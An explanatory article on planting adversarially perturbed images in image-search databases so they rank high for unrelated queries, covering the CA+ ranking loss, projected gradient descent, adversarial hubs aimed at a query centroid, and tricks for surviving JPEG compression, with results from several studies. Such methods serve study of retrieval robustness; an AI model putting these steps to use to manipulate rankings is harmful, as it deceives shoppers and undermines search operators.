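# Adversarial images planted in a search database to rise in the results

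## What does it mean to attack an image search from the database side?

An image search system takes a picture or a line of text as a query and returns the stored pictures that match it best. Shops use such systems to find a lamp like the one in a customer's photo, and Google Lens lets people point a phone at an object and search for it. La Prairie, a product manager at Google Search, says more than 1.5 billion people use Lens each month. The stored pictures are called the gallery, or database, and each one is a candidate.

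An attacker on the database side changes a picture's pixels by amounts too small to notice, then adds the picture to the database, where it ranks high in unrelated searches. The attacker doesn't alter the search software or the user's query. Raising a candidate image in the results by altering the image itself is called promotion.

### One search, step by step

The central part of the system is the embedding model, a neural network that turns an image or a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Training arranges these vectors so that similar things lie close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard routine, in which the system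 embeds the query, computes its cosine similarity with every vector in the gallery, ranks the candidates by similarity and returns the top k.

An image search system computes its gallery's vectors long before a query arrives. *From Pixels to Purchase* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the live system at the furniture retailer Wayfair, which embedded more than 200 million catalogue images in advance. The model is a fine-tuned version of OpenCLIP, an open-source relative of OpenAI's CLIP, which places pictures and captions in one shared space. When a customer uploads a photo, a detector picks out the objects in it, the same model embeds each of them, and an approximate nearest-neighbour search fetches the closest matches without comparing the query with all 200 million vectors.

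Suppose the query is a photo of a green armchair and the gallery holds four candidates. The similarities here are invented.

| Candidate | Similarity | Place | Similarity after the attack | Place after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green armchair | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Grey armchair | 0.77 | 2 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Sofa | 0.61 | 3 | 0.61 | 4 |
| Coffee mug | 0.18 | 4 | 0.88 | 1 |

If the page shows two images, the shopper at first sees two armchairs. Then the mug's seller swaps in an altered photo of the same mug, and the shopper sees a mug and one armchair. The other candidates keep their relative order, and each drops one place.

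An image search ranks images by their similarity to the query, so no fixed similarity counts as a match. In ImageBind, a model that embeds text, images, audio and other kinds of data together, Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.311 between images and their correct captions. That is enough for a correct image to rank above random ones, which average 0.014 against the texts.

This arithmetic does not check whether the mug looks like an armchair. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a blank canvas and altered random pixels, using only the similarity score as a guide, until the canvas scored as very similar to a chosen target. Their nearly blank images reached a top-1 retrieval rate of 94.1% against CLIP on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and 85.8% against DINOv3, a model trained on images without captions.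 A nearly blank picture would not help sell a mug, so this is not yet a useful way to promote one, but it does mean that a high similarity score is poor evidence of what a picture contains.

### Who can add an image, and what for

At many sites, anyone can add images to the search database. *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (Yada, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) describes the system at Mercari, a Japanese marketplace where more than 20 million monthly users buy from and sell to one another. A user only has to list an item for the system to embed its photo and add the vector to an index of tens of millions. When somebody later views another item, the system uses that item's vector as the query to fill a panel of visually similar goods.

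Zhang and colleagues name social media posts and product listings as galleries that outsiders fill, and advertisers add pictures in the same way. Web search is even more open. In *Ask a Techspert*, a Google explainer, McHugh-Johnson (2026) describes Lens as drawing on a library of billions of web results, so the people who publish crawled pages supply its contents.

The motive is usually money. Zhou, Wang and colleagues point out in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* that a product's sales follow its clicks, which depend heavily on its place in the results. Zhang and colleagues add spreading spam and misinformation as motives, and they also consider a vandal who only wants to make the search useless. The vandal can upload noise, but a seller or propagandist needs the altered image to still look like the product or carry the message.

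### Altering a candidate and altering a query

An attacker can change the picture somebody searches with instead of one in the database. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, distinguish the two attacks by what the attacker can access. A malicious seller can modify the photo of his own product. A "man in the middle", such as a crooked advertising company, can intercept a shopper's photo on its way to the search engine and modify it.

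The order attack by Zhou, Wang and colleagues works from the query side, and it reordered the top results of a real service. Its target was JD SnapShop, the photo search of the Chinese retailer JD.com, which returns the fifty products most similar to an uploaded picture. The attackers changed no pixel value in the query by more than 1 part in 255. After 200 test searches, they got the top five products to appear in the order they had chosen, which was first, fifth, fourth, third, second. The service allowed each user 500 searches a day. In a larger set of 204 trials, with random pictures, random target orders and only 100 test searches each, about 70% of the pairs among the top five ended up in the intended order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

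This attack affects only searches made with the altered picture, so someone has to search with it. The researchers imagine luring shoppers to fraudulent pages stocked with product photos prepared in advance. An altered candidate sits in the gallery, where the system can match it against any query until someone removes it. This wider reach makes promoting a candidate harder, because it has to suit the queries of many strangers, while an attacker who alters a query can tune the change to that query.

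Moving the query's vector also changes its distance to everything in the gallery, so the whole list can reshuffle and a search for a lamp may start returning toasters. Zhou, Niu and colleagues had to add a penalty to their query attack to keep the legitimate top results in place, which a candidate attack doesn't need.

Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, study how to defend systems that locate a camera by matching its view against photos of known places. After a 1/255 change to the query image, two current models returned the right first result at most 0.2% of the time. The paper excludes attacks on database images on the assumption that the operator builds the database offline and that it is read-only. That assumption is fair for a robot's map but not for a marketplace, where sellers add their own images.

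### How the pixels change

A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any of these numbers. With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Zhang and colleagues use 16/255, about 6% of the full range.

The budget is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. This convention comes from attacks on image classifiers and fits a seller only loosely, because shoppers don't have the original photo to compare. A seller might therefore be able to change the photo more without anyone noticing.

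Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, too many to adjust by hand. An attacker who has the embedding model can use calculus instead. He first chooses a loss, a number that falls as the attack improves, such as the negative cosine similarity between the altered image and a query. The candidate's rank is unsuitable as a loss because it changes only in whole places and so gives no slope to follow. He then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to adjust every value at once.

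Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats two moves. It shifts every value by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it pulls back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original, or outside the range a valid image can have. In symbols, with x for the altered image, α for the step size and L for the loss:

x ← clip( x − α · sign(∇L(x)) )

With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, the red value of 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stay at 128 as long as the gradient keeps pushing it upwards. Each change is tiny, but about 150,000 of them act together. Zhang and colleagues run 1,000 rounds.

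### What the attacker knows

PGD needs a model from which to compute gradients. The embedding model inside the attacked system is called the victim model. An attacker who has the victim model's full architecture and weights has white-box access and can run PGD on it directly. An attacker without them has black-box access. The attacker can then run PGD on another model, called the surrogate, and hope that the finished image also fools the victim. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Alternatively, the attacker can submit trial images to the victim and keep the changes that help.

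Zhang and colleagues argue that white-box access is realistic because many systems run public models. This is partly true of the two shops above. Both have disclosed that they started from public models of the same family, Wayfair from an OpenCLIP model and Mercari from a SigLIP model. Both then fine-tuned on their own product photos, and Mercari also compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 128. An outsider can therefore download a close relative of each shop's model, but not the model itself.

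Zhou, Wang and colleagues list several obstacles to trial and error. A commercial search engine gives out no gradients and rarely any similarity scores, shows only the top results, and may treat a burst of searches as an attack. Someone who tests a candidate image by searching for it must also upload each version and wait for it to enter the index. This takes hours for new products at Wayfair, but *OneVision* (2025), a paper on e-commerce image search, reports that updates take less than a second at JD.com.

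An attacker may lack the queries as well as the embedding model. In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, a paper largely from the network company Cisco, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can write to the index, knows the embedding model and has a sample of queries, but can't control what users search for. The sample is a generous assumption, because a search engine may not disclose its queries. In September 2026 Google began to show website owners which of their pages appear in searches made with a picture, and how often, but not the searches themselves, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Search Console gains Lens and Circle to Search data, without queries*. The counts can still help an attacker, since a jump after a new photo goes up may mean the photo is working. Attackers without a sample must use proxy queries from elsewhere, such as the captions of a public dataset.

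The planted image's rank also depends on how the other images in the gallery score. The mug's score of 0.88 puts it above two armchairs, but it would rank below a photo of the same chair at 0.97. How much the attacker needs to know about the other images depends on the method. The 2020 candidate attack uses them in its loss, but an attacker can make adversarial hubs, which are altered images that lie close to a great many queries at once, without knowing them.

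The last factor is the scoring rule, in which similarity is often only the first stage. Wayfair filters the nearest matches by country and catalogue rules, removes duplicates and re-ranks the rest. Mercari drops items whose price is far from that of the item being viewed and re-ranks the rest by category. A cheap mug could have the closest vector to an expensive armchair and still not appear in the results, and its seller would see only the final list.

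These gaps in the attacker's knowledge are independent. A study can call its attack black-box because the model is hidden, yet still give the attacker real user queries, so the label alone is not enough to judge how realistic the test was.

### When does a promotion count as a success?

Two common measures can give opposite impressions of the same attack. Zhou, Niu and colleagues use normalised rank, the candidate's position divided by the size of the gallery. The top is 0%, and a random candidate averages 50%. In one of their tests on Stanford Online Products, a collection of eBay product photos, the altered candidates averaged 2.0%. The test portion of the collection has 60,502 images, according to *Generalized Sum Pooling for Metric Learning* (2023), so 2.0% is about place 1,200, which no user sees. JD SnapShop returns fifty products, and a candidate in a gallery of that size would need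 a normalised rank below 0.083% to be among them. Because of rounding, a result printed as 0.0% could still mean place 30.

The top-k rate is the share of queries for which the attacker's image is among the first k results. Papers write it as R@k, mR@k, ASR@k or hit rate. It can be low even when the median rank is good. In a gallery of 5,000 images, Zhang and colleagues' altered images had a median rank of about 597, a normalised rank of 12%, which is far better than chance, but they reached the top ten for only 1.1% of queries.

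An average can also make a successful attack look like a failure. If a candidate ranks first for one query in ten and at random for the rest, its average normalised rank is about 45%, barely better than doing nothing. A seller would still prefer it to a candidate that ranks 1,200th for every query.

Top-k rates can also mislead, because they depend on the size of the gallery. Zhang and colleagues run one of their tests on 200 bird photos, where a random image makes the top ten for about 5% of queries. Among Wayfair's 200 million images, a random image would make the top ten for one in 20 million queries.

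## How is an image altered to rise for queries the attacker has chosen?

Suppose the mug's seller has white-box access to the shop's embedding model and knows a few of the photos that shoppers will search with. Zhou and colleagues published a method for this case in 2020 called CA+, a candidate attack that raises the rank. It runs PGD on the seller's photo. The main difficulty is finding a suitable loss.

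### From a rank to a loss

Let c be the original photo, r the change to its pixels, Q the set of chosen queries and X the gallery. The seller wants the altered photo, c + r, to have the lowest possible ranks, added up over the chosen queries:

minimise over r: Σ Rank(q, c + r), for all q in Q

As in any PGD attack, the perturbation r must stay within the budget ε and keep the image's pixel values in the valid range. Zhou and colleagues scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so their smallest budget, ε = 0.01, is about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

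Because ranks give PGD no slope to follow, Zhou and colleagues split each rank into comparisons. A candidate's rank is one more than the number of images that lie closer to the query. Write d(q, c) for the distance between two vectors, which is small when the images are similar. For every other image x in the gallery, the seller wants d(q, c) to be smaller than d(q, x). If it isn't, the difference between the two shows how far the candidate still has to go, and this difference changes smoothly with the pixels. If it already is, nothing remains to be done. Each comparison therefore becomes

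max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x))

and the CA+ loss adds this up over all chosen queries and all gallery images:

L(c) = Σ Σ max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x)), for all q in Q and all x in X

The CA+ formula is adapted from the triplet loss, which developers use to train many image search models. The triplet loss takes a query, an image that should rank ahead and an image that should rank behind, and it penalises the model unless the first image is closer to the query than the second by some margin. In CA+, the attacker's candidate is the image that should rank ahead, and the attack changes its pixels while the model stays fixed. CA+ also leaves out the margin, so once the candidate is closer to the query than a rival, moving it closer still does not reduce the loss for that pair. The candidate may therefore end up only barely ahead of its rivals. Swapping the two distances to the query gives the opposite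 attack, which pushes a competitor's photo down.

### A worked example

Take one query and three competitors, at distances of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 from it. The candidate starts at 0.8.

| Candidate's distance | Against 0.4 | Against 0.7 | Against 0.9 | Loss | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 |
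| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between the first two rows, the rank doesn't change but the loss falls by a fifth, and PGD follows that decrease. The competitor at 0.9 adds nothing to the loss because the candidate is already ahead of it. Once the candidate has passed every competitor, the loss is zero and the pixels stop changing.

The loss also falls faster when more images are ahead of the candidate. At a distance of 0.8, two competitors are ahead, so moving 0.01 closer lowers the loss by 0.02. At 0.5 only one is ahead, and the same move lowers the loss by 0.01. When there are several queries, those where the candidate ranks worse therefore get more weight. If it is in place 5,000 for one query and place 11 for another, the first counts about 500 times as much in the gradient. A seller would probably prefer to gain two places for the second query and get into the top ten. Because CA+ works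 mainly on the queries where the candidate ranks worst, it is better suited to improving the average rank than the top-k rate.

### Running the attack

The attack uses the usual PGD update, with the CA+ loss as L, and starts from the unaltered photo. The 2020 experiments ran it for only 10 to 30 steps, while Zhang and colleagues later used 1,000 for their hubs. At ε = 0.01 the attack took ten steps of 1/255. At ε = 0.3 it took thirty steps of 0.01, so a pixel could change by the full 0.3 only if every step moved it in the same direction, and longer runs might have worked better.

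In each round, the model re-embeds only the altered photo. The query and gallery vectors don't change, so the attacker can compute them once. But he does need them, because CA+ compares the candidate with the images it must overtake. A seller on a large marketplace can't easily download all of those images.

A simpler loss avoids this by adding up the distances from the candidate to the queries and ignoring the rest of the gallery. In the supplement to their paper, Zhou and colleagues argue that this loss can lead to a poor result. Suppose two queries lie 1.0 apart, and their nearest competitors are 0.5 from the first and 0.7 from the second. A candidate on the straight line between the queries, 0.4 from the first and 0.6 from the second, ranks first for both. If it were instead 0.1 from the first and 0.9 from the second, it would rank first for only one of them. The distances add up to 1.0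 in both cases, so the simpler loss has the same value at both points, unlike CA+.

In practice the simpler loss did only modestly worse than CA+. On a collection of handwritten digits, it brought candidates to an average normalised rank of 3.0% for one query and 22.2% for ten, compared with 2.1% and 17.9% for CA+. Part of this gap may not come from the loss. For a single query, both losses push the candidate straight towards the query, and PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so the two should give nearly the same image. The simpler loss therefore works almost as well for a seller who can't see the gallery.

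### What the 2020 experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested CA+ on three collections: MNIST, which holds handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST, which holds pictures of clothes, and Stanford Online Products, the eBay photos. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images are greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. The team trained a very small three-layer network on the digits and ResNet-18, a common network of moderate size, on the eBay photos. Before any attack, the first result showed the right digit for 99.1% of queries to the digit model and the right product for 63.1% of queries to the product model.

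The researchers used the test images as the gallery and chose the queries from it at random. They ran as many attacks as the gallery had images. In each attack, they altered a candidate image to rise for one, two, five or ten queries, then measured its average normalised rank for those same queries.

The table gives their results, with the approximate place in brackets. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have 10,000 test images each, and Stanford Online Products has 60,502.

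| Gallery | ε | One query | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 12.7% (1,270) | 17.4% (1,740) | 24.4% (2,440) | 30.0% (3,000) |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.1% (210) | 9.1% (910) | 13.0% (1,300) | 17.9% (1,790) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 1.3% (130) | 9.4% (940) | 16.0% (1,600) | 21.5% (2,150) |
| Stanford Online Products | 0.01 | 0.0% (30 or better) | 0.8% (480) | 2.0% (1,200) | 2.6% (1,600) |
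| Stanford Online Products | 0.06 | 0.0% (30 or better) | 0.2% (120) | 1.0% (600) | 1.5% (900) |

On the eBay photos, a change of about 2.5 steps out of 255 moved an arbitrary product photo from the middle of a list of 60,502 to near the top for one arbitrary query. This would be enough for a seller who cares about a single search, such as one that uses a rival's official product photo.

For ten queries, the average rank is about 1,600, far outside the fifty results JD SnapShop returns. The paper doesn't report top-k rates, which would show whether a few of the ranks were near the top.

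The digits needed a much larger change. At ε = 0.01, CA+ hardly moved them, from 50% to 44.6% for one query. The strongest results come from ε = 0.3, where a pixel can change by almost a third of the full range. A shopper would notice a change of that size in a product photo. In one example, a picture of a 7 rose from place 2,576 to first place for a query showing a 9.

These results all come from white-box attacks on ordinary models. An altered image ranks lower on other models than on the one the attacker used, and models trained on altered images resist the attack better.

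### Why are small pictures harder to promote?

A larger, more realistic photo is easier to manipulate than a tiny digit, partly because it has more pixel values. A digit has 784, and a colour photo at the size ResNet-18 takes has 150,528. Zhou and colleagues quote an argument by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who treat the network as roughly linear. If an image has k values, each with an average weight of h, then changing each value by ε in the right direction shifts the output by about ε × k × h. The budget limits each value separately, so the total shift grows with the size of the image.

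If the linear estimate held exactly and h were the same for both images, ε = 0.01 would give a shift of 1,505h on the colour photo. The digit would need ε = 1.92 to match it, almost twice the full range from black to white. This is only a rough guide, because real networks are not linear and a larger network can have smaller weights, but it fits the direction of the results.

Zhou and colleagues also suspect that difficult collections leave models more vulnerable, since training on them never reaches an ideal arrangement of vectors. They conclude that models in real applications could be easier to attack, because developers train them on larger and harder collections. The experiments don't establish this, because the image size, the network and the collection all changed between the digits and the eBay photos, and no test separates their effects.

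### Why are ten queries harder than one?

In every row of the table, results get worse as the number of queries grows. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) suggest two reasons in the extended version of their work, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*. A candidate can't be close to two queries that are far from each other, and the optimisation becomes harder because PGD follows only the local slope.

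The results for the eBay photos point to the first reason. Doubling the budget from 0.03 to 0.06 allowed larger changes to the pixels, but the average for ten queries stayed at 1.5%.

Two random queries show different digits nine times out of ten, and the gallery holds about 1,000 pictures of each digit. The model groups pictures of the same digit closely and keeps different digits apart. If the queries are a 3 and an 8, a candidate placed between the two groups can rank above most of the gallery for both, but it still ranks behind the 1,000 real 3s for one query and the 1,000 real 8s for the other. That puts it about 10% of the way down each ranking. The researchers trained four versions of the digit model, with different distances and training losses, and their results for two queries at ε = 0.3 were close to this rough estimate, at 8.5%, 9.1%, 9.9% and 10.0%.

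Stanford Online Products has only about five photos of each product, so a candidate that stays behind the real matches loses just a few places. This probably helps to explain why targeting several queries weakened the attack less there. It can't be the only reason, because results for two queries on the same collection were much worse in 2021.

### Does the way the model was trained matter?

Of the four versions of the digit model, some used cosine distance and others Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Some were trained with the triplet loss and others with the contrastive loss, which pulls pairs of the same class together and pushes other pairs apart. CA+ worked on all four, and at ε = 0.3 the averages for one query ranged from 1.8% to 5.8%.

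Zhou and colleagues conclude that contrastive training makes a model more robust, perhaps because it packs each class more tightly. Their figures for one query and the largest budget support this, with 5.8% for the contrastive model and 2.1% for the triplet model, both using cosine distance. Their other figures contradict it. At ε = 0.01, with Euclidean distance, CA+ reached 31.9% on the contrastive model and only 39.0% on the triplet model. For ten queries at ε = 0.3, with cosine distance, it reached 12.9% and 17.9% respectively. An operator could not use these results to choose a safe training method.

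### One change for many photos

A seller with 500 products would normally have to run CA+ 500 times. Zhou and colleagues also tried to find a single perturbation that raises any image to which it is added. The loss is the same as before, added up over a set of candidates C that all receive the same change r:

minimise over r: Σ L(c + r), for all c in C

A single shared perturbation was made from 500 digits, 5% of the MNIST gallery, and tested on another 500. For one query, the first group rose to an average position 18.1% of the way down the results and the new digits to 18.5%, so the perturbation works almost equally well on images it was not made for. It is much weaker than a perturbation made for one image, which reached 2.1%, or about place 210 in the results, compared with about place 1,850 for the new digits.

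On Fashion-MNIST the shared change was stronger, but in some cases it worked less well on new pictures. Across the four ways of training the model, it raised the pictures it was made from to ranks between 5.7% and 9.8%, and new ones to between 7.3% and 9.9%. The largest gap was between 5.8% for the original pictures and 9.6% for new ones. The researchers attribute the larger gaps to the greater variety of the clothes.

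A seller only has to make the pattern once. He can then add it to next month's products without running the model again, or give it to somebody who doesn't have the model. But both tests used small greyscale pictures of one object on a plain background. Product photos differ far more in layout, colour and lighting, so the gap between old and new images could be larger for them.

The same perturbation also raised new digits in the results for the query that the researchers had used to make it, but the test doesn't show whether it works for other queries. A seller who wants to appear in a different search may have to make a new perturbation.

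### What changed in 2021

Zhou and colleagues kept the CA+ loss in the 2021 version but changed most of the set-up. They ran 32 rounds in every test, used vectors of 512 numbers and scaled each vector to length one. They also added two collections of colour photos, CUB (birds) and CARS (cars). In both, the test images came from classes absent from training, which is closer to the situation of a shop that keeps adding new products.

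The attack still worked for one query. With a budget of 8/255, the average rank reached 0.0% on the birds, 0.2% on the cars and 0.1% on Stanford Online Products. In the Stanford gallery, 0.1% is around place 60, so even here the typical candidate might narrowly miss a page of fifty results.

Raising an image for several queries at once was harder than it had been in 2020. On the cars, with a budget of 2/255, the average position went from 0.5% of the way down the results for one query to 10.9% for two, 21.9% for five and 26.6% for ten. On Stanford Online Products, with a budget of 8/255, the result for two queries was 3.2%, or about place 1,900. The 2020 attack had reached 0.3%, about place 180, with a slightly smaller budget. Both experiments used ResNet-18, and the two models were almost equally good at ordinary search.

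The difference may come from scaling the vectors to length one, which places them all on the surface of a sphere. Without scaling, an attacker can move a candidate into the middle of the space, where it is fairly close to everything. Many current systems rank by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the 2021 figures probably apply better to them. Because two models with the same architecture and photos showed a tenfold difference, no single CA+ figure describes image search in general.

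### How far do these results apply to current models?

The CA+ results date from 2020 and 2021 and come from ResNet-18 and small digit networks, each trained on one narrow collection. Wayfair and Mercari now build on models from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which were trained on very large and varied sets of captioned images. The derivation applies unchanged to these models because it needs only a distance and a gradient, but the percentages may differ.

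Some recent work attacks current models with related losses, but alters the query rather than a candidate image. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* tests models with a loss that, like CA+, compares distances. It takes the distance from the altered query to the nearest correct photo and subtracts the distance to the nearest wrong one, so it uses two gallery images at a time, while CA+ uses all of them. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses a simpler attack on CLIP-based models, which pushes the query's vector as far as possible from its starting point. This attack needs no gallery images, but it has no target, so it can spoil a search without promoting any particular image. Neither result shows how high CA+ would lift a candidate on these models.

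## Can one image rise for queries the attacker has never seen?

CA+ raises a photo for a short list of queries the seller picks in advance, and it does worse with ten queries than with one. Most sellers would rather reach shoppers whose searches they can't predict. Later attacks made a single image come first for most of 25,000 text queries, of which the attacker had seen only 100. The queries in that test were captions, and the attacker had white-box access to the embedding model. Getting an image to the top was much harder for searches made with a photo.

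### Natural hubs

Some items turn up in far too many searches even without an attack. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, traced this to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They listed the k nearest neighbours of each point in a set and counted how many lists each point appeared in. A point with an unusually high count is a hub. Because every list has k places, the counts average k, and a hub's extra appearances leave fewer places for other points.

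In one experiment, Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution, listed the five nearest neighbours of each, and counted how often each point appeared in the lists. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and is 0 for a symmetrical one. The skewness of these counts was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100, where a few points took a large share of the places. Points that appear in no list are called antihubs. *GICDM* (2026), a paper on judging image generators, shows that their share also grows with the number of dimensions. Real data follow the same trend less strictly. Across 50 data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between skewness and the number of dimensions.

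Hubs lie closer to the middle of the data than other points do. In 100 dimensions, normally distributed points form a thin shell around the middle, with a radius of about 10 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. A point two standard deviations further in, at 8.6, has an average distance of about 13.2 to the other points, compared with 14.1 for a typical point. Since the distances from a typical point vary by only about 0.9, this difference gets the inner point into many more nearest-neighbour lists. Radovanović and colleagues proved that for normal data the difference keeps growing with the number of dimensions once that number is large enough. Real data usually form several clusters, and hubs tend to be near the middle of a cluster.

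Image search is a special case because it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. If the data are centred on zero and every vector is scaled to length one, all points are equally far from the centre, so none gains an advantage by being closer to it. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), this scaling cut the skewness for normally distributed data from 11.62 to 0.37.

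The vectors of an embedding model, however, are not centred on zero. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.219 between the ImageBind embedding of a random text and those of all the other texts. The average would be 0 if the vectors were spread evenly in every direction. The text vectors therefore share a direction, and any vector pointing that way is fairly close to all of them.

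A natural hub is still a weak form of promotion, because a seller can't count on owning one and it would come first in few searches. The team used MS COCO, a collection of everyday photos with five captions each, and searched a gallery of 5,000 photos with all 25,000 captions. The average photo came first for five captions. ImageBind's strongest natural hub came first for 102, or 0.4% of the searches.

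### The most retrievable image

In 2022, Zhu, Ning and colleagues, in *Most and Least Retrievable Images in Visual-Language Query Systems*, showed how to alter a photo so that it matches every keyword on a long list. In their example, an advertisement for dog treats also comes up in searches for "bald eagle" and "totem pole". Write S(x, K) for the cosine similarity between the altered image x and a keyword K. The loss is

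L(x) = −min S(x, K), over all keywords K on the list

Each step that lowers this loss raises the image's similarity to the keyword it currently matches worst. CA+ also favours the queries where a candidate does badly, but this loss can be computed from the keywords alone, without the gallery. The drawback is that equal similarities don't mean equal ranks. A similarity high enough to put the image first for "totem pole" may not be enough for "dog" if the gallery has many pictures of dogs.

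Zhu and colleagues replaced PGD with Auto-PGD, a variant that halves its step size when progress stalls. In a test with the names of 11 Paris landmarks and 100 rounds, the image made with Auto-PGD came first in over 80% of searches, compared with fewer than 15% for the one made with ordinary PGD.

The main experiments ran for 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, on three versions of CLIP. For MS COCO, the keyword list held 1,000 of the most common words in the captions, and the finished image came first for all of them on all three models. The researchers then searched with whole captions, which the attack had not used. The image came first for 88.6% of captions on the version built on ResNet-50 and for 89.2% on a larger ResNet. On ViT-B/32, a version built on a vision transformer, it came first for only 41.7% but was among the first 50 results for 92.2%. Without an attack,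 the right photo comes first for 27% to 32% of captions on these models.

These captions were only partly new to the attack. The keywords came from the captions, so the attacker already knew the vocabulary of the people searching. Even for keywords the attack had been given, the image did not always rank first. When the keywords were the 1,000 category names of ImageNet, it ranked first for 87.3% of them on ResNet-50 and 41.6% on ViT-B/32. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MS COCO is easier because its photos show several objects and so already match a range of words.

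An image that matches many keywords at once has to be in a small region of the embedding space, and a slight change to the file can push it out. In a test with ten ImageNet categories on ViT-B/32, JPEG compression cut the top-10 rate from 100% to 0.4%. When the researchers randomly resized the image and added noise during the attack, 60.1% survived compression. Many sites compress every uploaded photo, so a seller would need a precaution like this.

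### Aiming at the centre of the queries

The adversarial hub of Zhang and colleagues replaces the list of keywords with a single target. The attacker collects n sample queries, embeds them and scales each vector to length one. Call the results u₁ to uₙ. Their average is the centroid:

m = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

PGD then alters the photo so that its vector v points in the same direction as the centroid:

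L = −cos(v, m)

This maximises the photo's average similarity to the sample queries. For two vectors of length one, cosine similarity is the same as the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. Scale v to length one as well. Its average similarity to the queries is then

(v·u₁ + v·u₂ + … + v·uₙ) / n = v·m = ‖m‖ × cos(v, m)

where ‖m‖ is the length of the centroid. The queries fix that length, so the attacker can raise the average only by turning v towards m. When the two directions coincide, the cosine is 1 and the average equals ‖m‖. No other image can do better.

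Two queries in a two-dimensional space, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), have their centroid at (0.8, 0.4), which has a length of 0.894. An image whose vector points in that direction has a similarity of 0.894 to both queries. An image whose vector matches the first query exactly has similarities of 1 and 0.6, for an average of 0.8.

The length of the centroid also shows how similar the queries in a set are to each other, because its square equals the average similarity over all pairs of queries, including each query paired with itself. In a large set the self-pairs barely affect the average, so the average similarity of 0.219 between ImageBind's texts implies a centroid length of about √0.219 = 0.47. Zhang and colleagues measured a length of 0.454 for the captions, which is the highest average similarity to them that any image can reach on ImageBind.

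The hub loss closely resembles the simpler loss that Zhou and colleagues rejected in 2020. Neither accounts for the other images in the gallery, so a high average similarity to queries doesn't guarantee that the planted image will rank first for any particular one.

### One image against 25,000 captions

To test the attack, Zhang and colleagues picked a random photo from the 5,000 in the MS COCO gallery and a random 100 of the 25,000 captions. They used those captions to alter the photo, with a budget of 16/255, then added it to the gallery and searched with all 25,000. They did this 100 times for each model and averaged the results. The test queries included the 100 captions used in the attack, but these were only 0.4% of the total, too few to account for the result.

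| Model | Hub comes first | Hub in top ten | Right photo first, before | Right photo first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 99.0% | 48.4% | 10.9% |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 84.4% | 98.9% | 48.5% | 11.3% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 99.7% | 28.3% | 1.4% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 87.5% | 18.8% | 8.8% |

A random image would come first for 0.02% of captions. On ImageBind, the adversarial hub came first for an average of 21,136 captions, 207 times as many as the strongest natural hub. AudioCLIP, a model that also handles sound, was the most resistant, but it is poor at search even without an attack. Results also varied widely across its hubs, with a standard deviation of 18.7 percentage points.

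The rest of the results page hardly changes. On ImageBind, the right photo was among the first ten for 81.0% of captions before the attack and 79.8% after it. Someone who searches for a boy on a skateboard would see a mug, followed by the usual photos of skateboarders, and might take the mug for an advertisement or a glitch. The operator is more likely to notice, since one photo that tops thousands of unrelated searches would stand out in the logs.

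The hub's 84.4% on a transformer is not directly comparable with the 41.7% that the most retrievable image reached. Zhang and colleagues allowed twice the perturbation, used different trained models, and worked from real captions rather than the single words that Zhu and colleagues had. When the hub attack ran on ImageBind with a budget of 8/255, close to the one used in 2022, its top-1 rate fell to 62.8%. In both studies, the attacks worked much better on ResNet-50 than on the transformers.

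### Why are 100 captions enough?

The centroid of a sample of captions combines the direction that all captions share with an accidental part that comes from what happens to be in the sample, such as two captions about giraffes. The accidental part doesn't help with new queries, and it shrinks as the sample grows because unrelated details cancel out.

The average similarity of 0.219 is enough to estimate how quickly this happens. If a hub points exactly at the centroid of n random captions, its expected similarity to captions outside the sample is about

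0.219 / √(0.219 + 0.781/n)

One caption gives 0.22, ten give 0.40 and 100 give 0.46. An unlimited supply would give 0.47, so 100 captions give 98% of the maximum.

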